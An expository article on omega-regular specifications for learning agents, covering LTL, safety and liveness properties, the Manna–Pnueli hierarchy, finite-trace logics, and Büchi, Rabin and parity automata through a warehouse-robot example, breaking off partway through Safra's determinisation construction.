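# Omega-regular specifications for learned agents: Büchi and parity conditions as a language for safety and liveness

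## What is an omega-regular specification, and why give one to a learning agent?

An omega-regular specification is a rule that a finite automaton can use to divide a system's infinite behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of memory states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moving between states as it does so. An ordinary automaton accepts or rejects a sequence when the sequence ends, whereas an automaton for infinite behaviour never stops reading. Omega (ω) denotes an endless sequence, and "regular" comes from the regular languages, the sets of finite strings that ordinary automata recognise. Computer scientists developed these specifications for circuits and concurrent programs. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, designers can also use them to state a task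 as things the agent must never do and things it must keep doing.

A set of infinite sequences is omega-regular if it is a union of finitely many sets, each built from two regular sets of finite strings, U and V, where V does not contain the empty string. Each set built this way contains every infinite sequence that consists of one string from U followed by an infinite series of strings from V. For example, "visit the dock infinitely often" is omega-regular because it can be built from a U that contains only the empty string and a V that contains every finite string ending at the dock.

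### The environment, the policy and the run

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) traces MDPs to the work of Bellman and Howard in the 1950s. An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a starting state s₀, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

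Suppose a robot carries goods in a warehouse. Its state is its position on the floor and the pending requests. Its actions are to move one square, pick up or put down. New requests arrive at random, and a wheel sometimes slips, so a move north may end one square to the east.

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from what has happened so far, possibly at random. When the robot follows a policy π, it produces a run: one infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. The probability that a run begins with a particular finite stretch is a product with two factors per step, one for the policy's choice and one for the environment's response:

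$$\Pr(s_0a_0s_1\ldots s_t)=\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_0a_0\ldots s_i)\;P(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})$$

These finite products fix the probability of every set of infinite runs that an omega-regular specification can pick out.

A labelling function connects the model to human concerns by attaching to each state the basic facts that are true there, such as "in the hazard zone" or "at the dock". A specification refers only to these labels, so it does not depend on any one set of states and actions, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The same specification applies to another warehouse with a different floor plan, as long as someone supplies the labels.

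### Three demands in temporal logic

Suppose the owner of the warehouse wants three things from the robot. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of labels over time, states them as follows:

- never enter the hazard zone: G ¬hazard
- return to the dock again and again: GF dock
- serve every request eventually: G(request → F served)

The sign ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". G stands for "always" (globally) and F for "eventually" (finally). X means "at the next step", so G(alarm → X stopped) means that the robot is stopped one step after any alarm. U means "until", so φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now until then. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step.

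The order of the operators matters. GF dock means that at every moment the robot is in the dock or will be there later, so it must visit infinitely often. FG dock means that the robot eventually stays in the dock forever.

The third formula sets no deadline, and a single "served" step counts as answering every earlier request. An owner who wants to be sure each customer is served therefore needs a separate pair of labels for each one. The stricter variant G(request → (request U served)), which *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) gives in terms of requests and grants, also requires the request to stay active until the robot has dealt with it.

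The three formulas joined by "and" make one specification. The running example in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), has a similar specification, in which an office robot must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Some omega-regular specifications cannot be written in LTL. For example, no LTL formula over the label "scan" expresses "The robot scans its surroundings at every even-numbered step", with no constraint on the odd-numbered steps.

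A run either satisfies a specification or does not. A policy has a satisfaction probability, the probability that a run it produces meets the specification:

$$J_\varphi(\pi)=\Pr_\pi\{\text{runs whose sequence of labels satisfies }\varphi\}$$

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut past the hazard zone, but each crossing puts it in the zone with probability 0.01. A robot that takes the shortcut once and the long way ever after satisfies G ¬hazard with probability 0.99, while one that takes the shortcut on every trip forever satisfies it with probability 0, because the chance of avoiding the zone on all n crossings, 0.99ⁿ, approaches 0 as n grows. Satisfying a specification with probability 1 is slightly weaker than satisfying it in every run. If a lift door opens with probability one half at each attempt, a run in which it never opens is possible, but such runs have probability 0, so the door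 eventually opens with probability 1.

### Rewards and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a different statement of the task. The designer attaches a number, the reward, to each transition, and the agent looks for a policy that collects as much as possible. An endless run can add up to an infinite total, so the field uses two ways of condensing it. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted reward of a policy is

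$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\Big]$$

and its limit-average reward is the long-run mean per step,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} r_k\Big].$$

The learner knows the states and actions but not the probabilities P. It has a simulator, which may be the physical robot itself, and Alur and colleagues reduce this to two functions: one returns the system to its starting state, and the other takes an action and samples the next state. A model-based learner estimates P from such samples and then plans with the estimate. A model-free learner skips the estimate. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps a number Q(s, a) for the worth of each action in each state, and after a sampled transition from s to s′ with reward r it makes the update

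$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big),$$

where α is a small step size. The learned policy takes the action with the highest number. Where there are too many states for a table, a neural network takes its place.

Rewards and satisfaction probabilities can rank the same policies in opposite orders. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that carries over to the dock. One policy docks every tenth step. With probability one half, the other docks at every step; otherwise it never docks. The first policy is better for GF dock, which it satisfies with probability 1, against 0.5 for the second. But if each docking earns a reward of 1, the limit averages are 0.1 and 0.5, and the discounted rewards with γ = 0.99 are about 9.6 and 50, so the second policy scores about five times as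 high by either measure. The rankings differ because GF dock requires only that the dockings never cease, however infrequent they are.

### Why not simply write a reward?

The most common argument for specifications is that people write rewards badly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to stay at the water and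 drink. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Automating reward design has not removed the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On a benchmark of simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 learned policies reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons of force.

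A designer who thinks to limit contact force can state that limit in one line with G. But neither study compared rewards with temporal specifications, so they show that rewards are hard to write and leave open whether formulas are easier. The grid world's true objective is also to maximize the number of well-fed steps, which a specification that a run either meets or fails does not directly express.

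A stronger argument is that, as Alur and colleagues observe, one can check whether a finished policy meets a logical requirement independently of the process that produced it. G ¬hazard means the same thing whichever algorithm trained the robot and whatever bonuses the engineers added to speed up training. Given a finite model of the system, model checking explores all its possible executions and either confirms the specification or returns a run that breaks it. The specification also helps the learner, which can have the formula from the start but discovers rewards only by exploring. Both benefits depend on accurate labels. If the hazard sensor is wrong, a correct proof that the robot never reaches a state labeled "hazard" does not show that it avoids real hazards.

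Many agents have no natural last step. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that much of reinforcement learning's success has come in tasks that end and restart, like board games, whereas monitoring and industrial process control continue indefinitely. Discounting suits such work poorly. At γ = 0.99, a docking 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its undiscounted value. Moving γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight but makes learning slower and less stable, and how close γ must be depends on probabilities the learner does not know. Kazemi and colleagues also stress the need for memory. The robot's present state and action may not show whether an old request is still outstanding, so a reward that depends only on them cannot take it into account. An automaton that follows the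 run supplies this memory.

### From circuits to learning agents

These ideas predate reinforcement learning. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church proposed using logic to state what a circuit should do over time, and asked how to decide whether a given circuit complies. Julius Richard Büchi in effect answered him in 1962. By Vardi's account, Büchi extended finite automata to infinite sequences and showed how to turn any sentence of a certain logic, which can refer to moments in time and sets of moments, into an equivalent automaton. This automaton accepts a sequence if it can visit marked states infinitely often while reading the sequence. The omega-regular sets are exactly the sets of sequences that such automata accept.

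The philosopher Arthur Prior devised temporal logic in the 1950s while thinking about free will and divine foreknowledge. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, applied it to software, with particular attention to operating systems and other programs for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation". The older notion of correctness, that a program ends with the right answer, was useless for these programs. Pnueli replaced it with invariance, where a property holds throughout, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. The leading example of eventuality was an operating system that grants each incoming request, which is almost word for word the third demand on the warehouse robot.

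In the 1980s, researchers extended verification to randomised programs. Lehman and Shelah (1982) and Hart and Sharir (1984) counted such a program as correct if it meets its specification with probability one. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, treated programs with several processes, where a scheduler decides which process moves next and the program must succeed under every scheduler. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, showed that verification takes time polynomial in the size of the program but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that no method is essentially faster in the worst case. A scheduler that picks the next move from the history so far is a policy. Verification determines how badly the worst policy can do, and, as Baier and colleagues explain, the same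 theory can be used to design a controller by finding the best policy instead.

That theory assumed known probabilities. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues dropped this assumption in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They translated an LTL formula into an automaton, ran it alongside the environment, and gave positive rewards in the automaton's good states and negative ones in its bad states, so that any reward-maximising learner could be applied. They tried the method on a grid world and a network of traffic lights. Hahn and colleagues credit them with the first model-free treatment of the problem. The 2014 algorithm does keep a table of estimated transition probabilities, but a model-free learner could use the same rewards. Hahn and colleagues also showed that those rewards can lead the learner to the wrong policy. Later work kept the general method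 but changed the automaton, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes translating the LTL formula into a type of Büchi automaton as the standard approach.

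## How do safety, liveness and finite-horizon requirements differ?

A robot breaks the requirement "never enter the hazard zone" at the step when it enters the zone. If it stops returning to the dock, it also breaks "return to the dock again and again", but at no particular step, because it could always still go back. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the first kind of requirement a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and the second a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport's main example of safety was two processes sharing a message buffer, where the sender must never add to a full buffer and the receiver must never take from an empty one. The example of liveness was that a program eventually terminates.

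Safety properties alone make a poor specification, because doing nothing usually satisfies them. Manna and Pnueli (1990) give the classic example in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*. If a designer requires only that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, a program that never lets either of them use it meets the requirement. Similarly, a warehouse robot that stays parked satisfies G ¬hazard. Adding G(request → F served) rules this out.

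### Bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. A prefix of a run is a finite stretch that starts at its first step. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a prefix that no continuation can repair:

$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta:\;\sigma_{i}\,\beta\notin P$$

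Here σᵢ is the first i steps of σ, and β is any infinite sequence that follows them. Such a prefix is called a bad prefix. For G ¬hazard, the bad prefixes are those that contain a hazard step.

P is a liveness property if every finite stretch α has some continuation that satisfies P:

$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\;\alpha\beta\in P$$

GF dock passes this test because, however long the robot has been away, a continuation in which it docks at every step satisfies the formula. Alpern and Schneider argue that the definition can't be any looser. If no continuation of some finite prefix could satisfy the property, that prefix would be a "bad thing" that the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also note that a bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, while a good thing may be spread over the whole run, as an endless series of dockings is.

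The continuation β can be any sequence, including one that the environment could never produce. GF dock is therefore a liveness property even though a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft will not dock again.

Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the distance left to the dock, and shows that it falls until the good thing happens.

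### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness. For example, the requirement that the robot hold a parcel level until it reaches the dock, written level U dock, has a safety part (the parcel never tilts before the robot reaches the dock) and a liveness part (the robot eventually reaches the dock, written F dock). A robot can meet the safety part alone by holding the parcel level forever and never arriving, or the liveness part alone by tipping the parcel over and then driving to the dock.

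Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the proof, a finite stretch is hopeless for a property P if no continuation of it satisfies P.

- Let S contain the runs that have no hopeless prefix. S is a safety property, because a hopeless prefix puts every continuation outside S.
- Let L contain the runs that satisfy P, together with the runs that have a hopeless prefix. L is a liveness property, because a stretch that is not hopeless has a continuation in P, and any continuation of a hopeless stretch is in L.

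A run in both S and L has no hopeless prefix, so it must satisfy P. Conversely, every run that satisfies P is in both sets. If P is omega-regular, so are S and L. As Manolios and Trefler recount, Alpern and Schneider later showed how to turn a Büchi automaton for P into one automaton for S and another for L.

A less familiar theorem in the 1985 paper states that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, even the property that no run satisfies. For example, "eventually stay in the dock forever" and "eventually stay out of the dock forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Checking that each liveness requirement is achievable on its own therefore does not show that a robot can meet them all.

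### "Not in the next thousand steps" and "never"

A finite-horizon requirement is different again. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call a formula finitary if there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. People easily confuse three demands on the warehouse robot:

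- no hazard during the first 1,000 steps, which is finitary
- no hazard ever, which is a safety property with no horizon
- docking infinitely often, which is a liveness property

The gap between the first two is easy to underestimate. Suppose a policy has a 0.0001 chance of entering the hazard zone at each step, independently of what happened before. The chance that it has stayed out for n steps is 0.9999ⁿ:

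| Steps | Chance of no violation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| no limit | 0 |

A policy that scores above 90% on a 1,000-step test can have zero probability of satisfying G ¬hazard, which requires it to avoid the hazard forever. Even a perfect test record cannot rule this out. A policy with a three-in-a-million risk of violation per step has about a 5% chance of completing a million steps without one, so a clean record of that length cannot exclude such a risk with more than about 95% confidence. A policy with that risk would again have only about a 5% chance of completing the next million steps without a violation.

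The robot has a chance of satisfying G ¬hazard only if its risks at each step add up to a finite total. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds this condition into a shield, a component that overrides an agent's risky actions. If the designer accepts a total risk ε over an episode of T steps, the shield can allow a risk of ε/T at each step. With ε = 0.05 and T = 1,000, that is 0.00005. Over an endless run, any constant positive allowance would eventually exceed ε in total, so the allowances must form a series that sums to at most ε, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on.

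A robot with finite memory in a finite MDP cannot keep shrinking its risk in this way forever. If it keeps returning to situations where the hazard is possible, it will enter the zone with probability 1. It satisfies G ¬hazard with positive probability only if it can reach a pattern of behaviour in which the risk is exactly zero.

### What a deadline changes

"Every request is served eventually" is a liveness property, because a late delivery can always still come. Adding a deadline of k steps makes it a safety property:

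$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{request}\rightarrow(\text{served}\lor\mathsf{X}\,\text{served}\lor\dots\lor\mathsf{X}^k\,\text{served})\big)$$

Xᵏ stands for X repeated k times. A request followed by k steps without service is now a bad prefix, which nothing the robot does later can repair. The requirement is still not finitary, because a new request can arrive and its deadline can pass at any point in the run.

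Deadlines have a practical advantage over "eventually", since no robot runs forever and a delivery that arrives after a thousand years is useless to the customer. But chance makes permanent deadlines hard to keep. Suppose each delivery needs the lift from the earlier example, whose door opens on half of all attempts, and the robot can try once per step. The chance that the first 20 attempts all fail is about one in a million. If requests never stop, however, some delivery will meet 20 failures in a row with probability 1, so the probability of satisfying "every request is served within 20 steps" is zero. It is also zero for any other fixed number of steps, even though "every request is served eventually" has probability 1.

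Over 10,000 deliveries, there is about a 0.99 chance that the door never fails 20 times in a row. The owner can therefore require a deadline over a limited number of deliveries, or eventual service over an unlimited number, but the robot cannot meet a deadline forever in this building. Requiring eventual service is also useful in design, because the owner doesn't have to guess k and a policy that fails this requirement will miss every deadline.

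### Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy

Docking at least once, eventually staying docked forever and docking infinitely often are all liveness properties. Manna and Pnueli classify properties more finely, starting from a test on finite histories, such as whether the robot is in the dock at the last step. They apply this test to a run's history after every step, and the property's class depends on how often the history must pass.

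| Class | How often the history must pass | Demand on the robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Settled by step H | Stay out of the hazard zone for the first three steps | ¬hazard ∧ X ¬hazard ∧ XX ¬hazard |
| Safety | Always | Never enter the hazard zone | G ¬hazard |
| Guarantee | At least once | Visit the charging station | F charger |
| Obligation | A combination of safety and guarantee | If the alarm ever sounds, send a report at some time | F alarm → F report |
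| Recurrence | Infinitely often | Keep returning to the dock | GF dock |
| Persistence | Always, from some point on | Eventually keep to the marked lane for good | FG lane |
| Reactivity | A combination of recurrence and persistence | If requests never stop, deliveries never stop | GF request → GF served |

Manna and Pnueli use "finitary" for any set of finite sequences. The definition of the class in the first row follows Yang and colleagues, who identify it with the formulas that are both safety and guarantee properties. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) describes the same class as the properties expressible with X as the only temporal operator. Reactivity, at the other end, contains every omega-regular property.

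Higher classes include lower ones. For example, safety properties are also recurrence properties, because the robot never enters the hazard zone exactly when "no hazard so far" is true infinitely often. Recurrence also includes G(request → F served), which holds exactly when infinitely many steps have no outstanding request. The reactivity formula in the table is weaker because it lets the robot ignore any finite number of requests, although Manna and Pnueli remark that a sensible implementation would still try to answer them all.

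This classification cuts across the division into safety and liveness. F charger, GF dock and FG lane are liveness properties from three different classes, whereas level U dock is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, since no continuation can satisfy it after an early tilt. Standard control exercises also fall into different classes. Yang and colleagues write balancing a pole on a cart as G up, driving a weak car up a hill as F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there as FG up. The class also affects learning. They prove that a learner can have a PAC guarantee in an unrestricted environment only for finitary formulas.

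Software engineers seem to need safety most often. The software tool Spot can find the lowest class to which a formula belongs. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* applies it to 55 LTL patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. It put 37 in safety, 12 in recurrence, two each in obligation and reactivity, and one each in guarantee and persistence. None was finitary. The counts don't show how often engineers use each pattern, but they suggest that fixed-horizon requirements are a small part of what people want to specify.

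### What an observer can conclude from a finite run

An inspector who has watched the robot for a million steps can give a final verdict on any finitary requirement whose horizon has passed. The only possible final verdict is failure for G ¬hazard and success for F charger, because the robot may still enter a hazard or visit the charging station later.

No finite run can settle whether a robot satisfies GF dock or FG lane. A robot that has docked every ten steps for a million steps may never dock again, and one that has never docked may still start docking regularly. *Reactive Safety* (2011) likewise notes that runtime monitors, programs that watch a system as it operates, can check safety properties, but that no finite trace conclusively shows that a system has violated a liveness property.

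Testers who care about GF dock therefore usually need a substitute with a numerical bound, such as "never go more than 50 steps without docking". The substitute is a safety property, so a test can detect a violation. But a robot that docks every 60 steps satisfies GF dock and fails the substitute. A robot can also pass the test by docking every 40 steps, then violate GF dock by never docking again after the test ends.

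These limits apply to someone who has only the record of the run. *Reactive Safety* shows that the class of safety properties grows considerably if one separates a system's inputs from its outputs. A full model, consisting of the robot's policy and the warehouse's transition probabilities, helps even more because one can use it to calculate the probability of satisfying GF dock without watching the robot.

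### Temporal logic on finite runs

Many tasks end, and some researchers write requirements for them in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences. The standard reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf keeps LTL's symbols, but its sequences have a last step. G means "at every step until the end", and F means "at some step before or at the end". X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last step.

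These changes can drastically alter a formula's meaning. On a finite sequence, GF dock requires that at every step the robot is in the dock then or later. Nothing comes after the last step, so the robot must be in the dock at that step, and if it is, the requirement is met at every earlier step too. FG dock requires the robot to stay docked from some step onward, and since that step can be the last one, it reduces to the same condition. The two formulas differ sharply on infinite runs, but on finite ones both require only that the robot end in the dock. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that wanders for 999 steps and then docks satisfies GF dock, but one that docks every ten steps and is out of the dock at the last step violates it.

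De Giacomo and Vardi warn that LTLf is less expressive than it first appears. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found that researchers had "(wrongly) blurred" the finite and infinite readings. They suggest that the confusion may have lasted because formulas are often insensitive to the difference. GF dock is sensitive to it, so anyone who trains an agent in episodes needs to know which reading the reward implements.

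LTLf is computationally attractive because its formulas can be translated into ordinary finite automata, which have a unique smallest form and can be made deterministic (with one possible move for each symbol) fairly efficiently. Automata on infinite sequences are much harder to make deterministic. But Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues observe in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) that formulas over finite sequences cannot express some specifications of interest, including recurrence and persistence.

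The logic LTLf+ applies finite-horizon tests to infinite runs by building Manna and Pnueli's construction into its syntax. The designer writes a test in LTLf and then states whether it must hold for every prefix of the infinite run, for some prefix, for infinitely many prefixes, or for all but finitely many. "Infinitely many prefixes end in the dock" means the same as GF dock in LTL over infinite runs, and "all but finitely many prefixes end in the dock" means the same as FG dock. These statements can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and the resulting logic can express exactly what LTL can.

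Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, give the first translation from LTL into LTLf+. They rewrite the formula as a combination of recurrence and persistence formulas, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translate the result in linear time. The full construction, from LTL to a deterministic automaton, is still doubly exponential in the worst case, which is asymptotically no worse than existing methods. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies the new logics to Markov decision processes.

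## How do Büchi and parity conditions judge an infinite run?

A formula such as GF dock describes acceptable runs, but a planner or learner needs something that can follow a run step by step. An automaton on infinite words does this with finite memory. It consists of a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ and an acceptance condition. Each letter of the alphabet is one possible combination of true labels, such as "at the dock, no request". At each step of the robot's run, the automaton reads that step's letter σ and moves from its state q to δ(q, σ), so it passes through an infinite sequence of states. We call this sequence a path to distinguish it from the robot's run, though the literature also calls it a run.

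An infinite run has no last state, so the acceptance condition depends on Inf, the set of states that the run visits infinitely often. Under a Büchi condition, the designer marks some states, and the automaton accepts the run if Inf contains at least one of them.

The automaton for GF dock has two states, Away, where it starts, and Docked, which is marked. From either state, a step at the dock leads to Docked and any other step leads to Away. Here are its verdicts on two robots:

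| Robot's behaviour | Path | Inf | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docks at every third step | Away, Away, Away, Docked, Away, Away, Docked, … | Away and Docked | Accept |
| Docks at each of the first 1,000 steps, then never again | Away, Docked (1,000 times), Away, Away, … | Away | Reject |

The second robot's thousand dockings count for nothing, because no finite part of a path can affect Inf.

The other two demands on the warehouse robot need only two states each. For G ¬hazard, the marked state is Safe, and a hazard step leads to Broken, which the automaton can never leave. For G(request → F served), the marked state is Clear. A request without service leads to Waiting, and a "served" step leads back to Clear. To check all three demands together, one can run the three automata side by side with a counter that advances when the first reaches a marked state, then the second, then the third,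 and then starts again. The counter completes infinitely many rounds exactly when all three automata accept. In general, k deterministic Büchi automata with s₁, …, sₖ states combine into one with k·s₁⋯sₖ states (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018, *One Theorem to Rule Them All*), which gives 3·2·2·2 = 24 states for the warehouse robot.

The machine for GF dock, when run as an ordinary automaton on finite strings, accepts the histories that end at the dock. Every deterministic Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run exactly when it would accept infinitely many of the run's prefixes as finite strings. That is Manna and Pnueli's definition of a recurrence property, so deterministic Büchi automata can recognise only recurrence properties.

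### Why "eventually always" needs a guess

The persistence formula FG lane requires the robot to keep to the marked lane from some point on. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. Suppose one did, and we gave it a run built as follows.

1. Keep the robot in the lane. If it stayed there forever, the run would satisfy FG lane, so the automaton must reach a marked state after some finite number of steps.
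2. At that moment, take the robot out of the lane for one step and then return it. Staying in the lane from now on would still satisfy the formula, so the automaton must reach a marked state again.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The automaton accepts the resulting run because it visits marked states infinitely often. But the robot also leaves the lane infinitely often, which violates FG lane. The argument needs a deterministic automaton because the path through a finite prefix must not depend on what comes afterwards.

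*Certifying Inexpressibility* (Kupferman and Sickert, 2021) turns this into a game. After each step, Prover announces whether the automaton is in a marked state, and Refuter chooses the robot's next step. Refuter wins by choosing a step outside the lane after every "marked" and a step inside it after every "unmarked", which makes the automaton's verdict wrong however Prover plays. The paper also shows that the argument, which it credits to Landweber, covers every omega-regular property that deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise. For each such property, there are finite strings x, x₁ and x₂ such that a run satisfies the property if it starts with x, continues with any finite mixture of x₁ and x₂, and then repeats x₁ forever. A run violates the property if it starts with x and continues with a mixture of x₁ and x₂ in which x₂ appears infinitely often. For FG lane, x is empty, x₁ is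 a step in the lane and x₂ is a step outside it.

Nondeterminism repairs the problem. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves for the same letter, and it accepts a run if at least one of its possible paths meets the acceptance condition. For FG lane, two states are enough:

- Watching, the starting state, allows the automaton to stay whatever the robot does. On any step in the lane, it may instead move to Committed.
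- Committed, the marked state, allows it to stay as long as the robot is in the lane. It has no move for a step outside the lane, so a path that gets there too early dies.

If the robot leaves the lane for the last time at step 500, the path that moves to Committed at step 501 stays there forever, so the automaton accepts. If the robot keeps leaving the lane, every path either runs out of transitions or stays in Watching forever, so the automaton rejects.

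An automaton that "guesses" a move accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices succeeds, so the guess is neither random nor required to be correct. This works for someone analysing a complete run, but a robot in the middle of its run cannot know whether it has left the lane for the last time. An agent that must make these choices during the run needs a good-for-MDPs automaton, in which having to choose early does not lower the highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification.

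### Co-Büchi, Rabin, Muller and parity conditions

An automaton can avoid guessing by using a stronger acceptance condition. A co-Büchi condition accepts a path if it visits a set of bad states only finitely often. A deterministic co-Büchi automaton for FG lane needs just two states, "in the lane" and "outside", with "outside" as the bad state. But co-Büchi conditions have the opposite weakness, since no deterministic co-Büchi automaton recognises GF dock.

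A Rabin condition combines the two. It consists of pairs (B₁, G₁), …, (Bₖ, Gₖ) of bad and good sets of states, and it accepts a path if, for at least one pair, the path visits Bᵢ finitely often and Gᵢ infinitely often. One pair is enough for "eventually keep to the lane for good, and keep docking", with the off-lane states as B and the docked states as G. A second pair could allow the robot to settle on a different lane instead. A Muller condition explicitly lists the permitted values of Inf. In the automaton for GF dock, the permitted values are {Docked} and {Away, Docked}.

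A parity condition gives every state or transition a number and accepts if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Both simpler conditions are special cases:

- Büchi: marked states get 2 and all others get 1. The largest recurring number is 2 if the path keeps visiting marked states, and 1 otherwise.
- Co-Büchi: bad states get 1 and all others get 0. The largest recurring number is 0 if the path eventually avoids the bad states, and 1 otherwise.

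Parity conventions vary, so they are worth checking before using a published automaton or software tool. Kupferman and Sickert accept a run when the largest recurring number is odd, while Piterman's *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2007) accepts a run when the smallest is even.

A parity automaton for the requirement "if alarms recur forever, resets recur forever", or GF alarm → GF reset, needs only one state. Each transition is numbered 2 if the step has a reset, 1 if it has an alarm but no reset, and 0 if it has neither.

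| What happens | Largest number seen infinitely often | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Resets recur forever, with or without alarms | 2 | Accept |
| Alarms recur forever, but resets stop | 1 | Reject |
| Alarms and resets both stop | 0 | Accept |

No deterministic automaton can recognise this requirement with fewer numbers. On runs with no resets, the requirement reduces to FG ¬alarm, which no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. On runs with an alarm at every step, it reduces to GF reset, which no deterministic co-Büchi automaton can recognise.

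Larger numbers add further levels of priority. If a critical fault gets 3 and a full restart gets 4, a run with infinitely many critical faults is accepted only if it also has infinitely many full restarts. Infinitely many ordinary resets are enough when only ordinary alarms recur forever. Kupferman and Sickert describe the resulting hierarchy as infinite and strict, which means that however many numbers a designer allows, some omega-regular specifications need more.

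*Optimal Transformations of Muller Conditions* (2020) lists several reasons to prefer parity, including its simplicity and that players of parity games need no memory. Parity conditions are also easy to negate, since adding 1 to every number turns a deterministic automaton for a specification into one for its violation without changing the states. The negation of a Rabin condition, by contrast, is a Streett condition, which requires every pair to satisfy a requirement of the same form as the alarm example.

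### How determinisation works

Most of these conditions have the same expressive power, though they differ in convenience. Nondeterministic Büchi automata and deterministic Muller, Rabin and parity automata all recognise exactly the omega-regular sets. McNaughton proved this for Muller automata in 1966, and in 1988 Safra gave a construction for Rabin automata that needs far fewer states. Deterministic Büchi and co-Büchi automata are strictly weaker.

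A deterministic Rabin automaton with n states and k pairs can be converted into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with only n(k + 1) states. The Büchi automaton has one copy of the Rabin automaton for waiting and one for each pair, with that pair's bad states removed. It guesses which pair will succeed and when that pair's bad states will stop appearing, then moves from the waiting copy to the copy for that pair.

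The opposite direction, which removes the guesses, is much harder. The usual method for finite strings is the subset construction, which tracks the set of states the automaton could be in, but it fails on infinite runs. Suppose a robot leaves the lane at every second step. After each step in the lane, the set for the FG lane automaton is {Watching, Committed}, so it contains a marked state infinitely often. But a different path reaches that marked state each time, and each of those paths ends one step later.

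Safra's construction keeps the paths apart by arranging sets of states in a tree. Its main steps, in Piterman's account, are:

- The root holds all the states that the automaton could be in.
- Whenever a set in the tree contains marked states, the construction gives it a new child that holds just those states.
- If the same state appears in two siblings, it remains only in the older one.
- If the children of a set together contain all its states, every path that the set follows has visited a marked state since the last such moment. The construction then flags the set and deletes its descendants.

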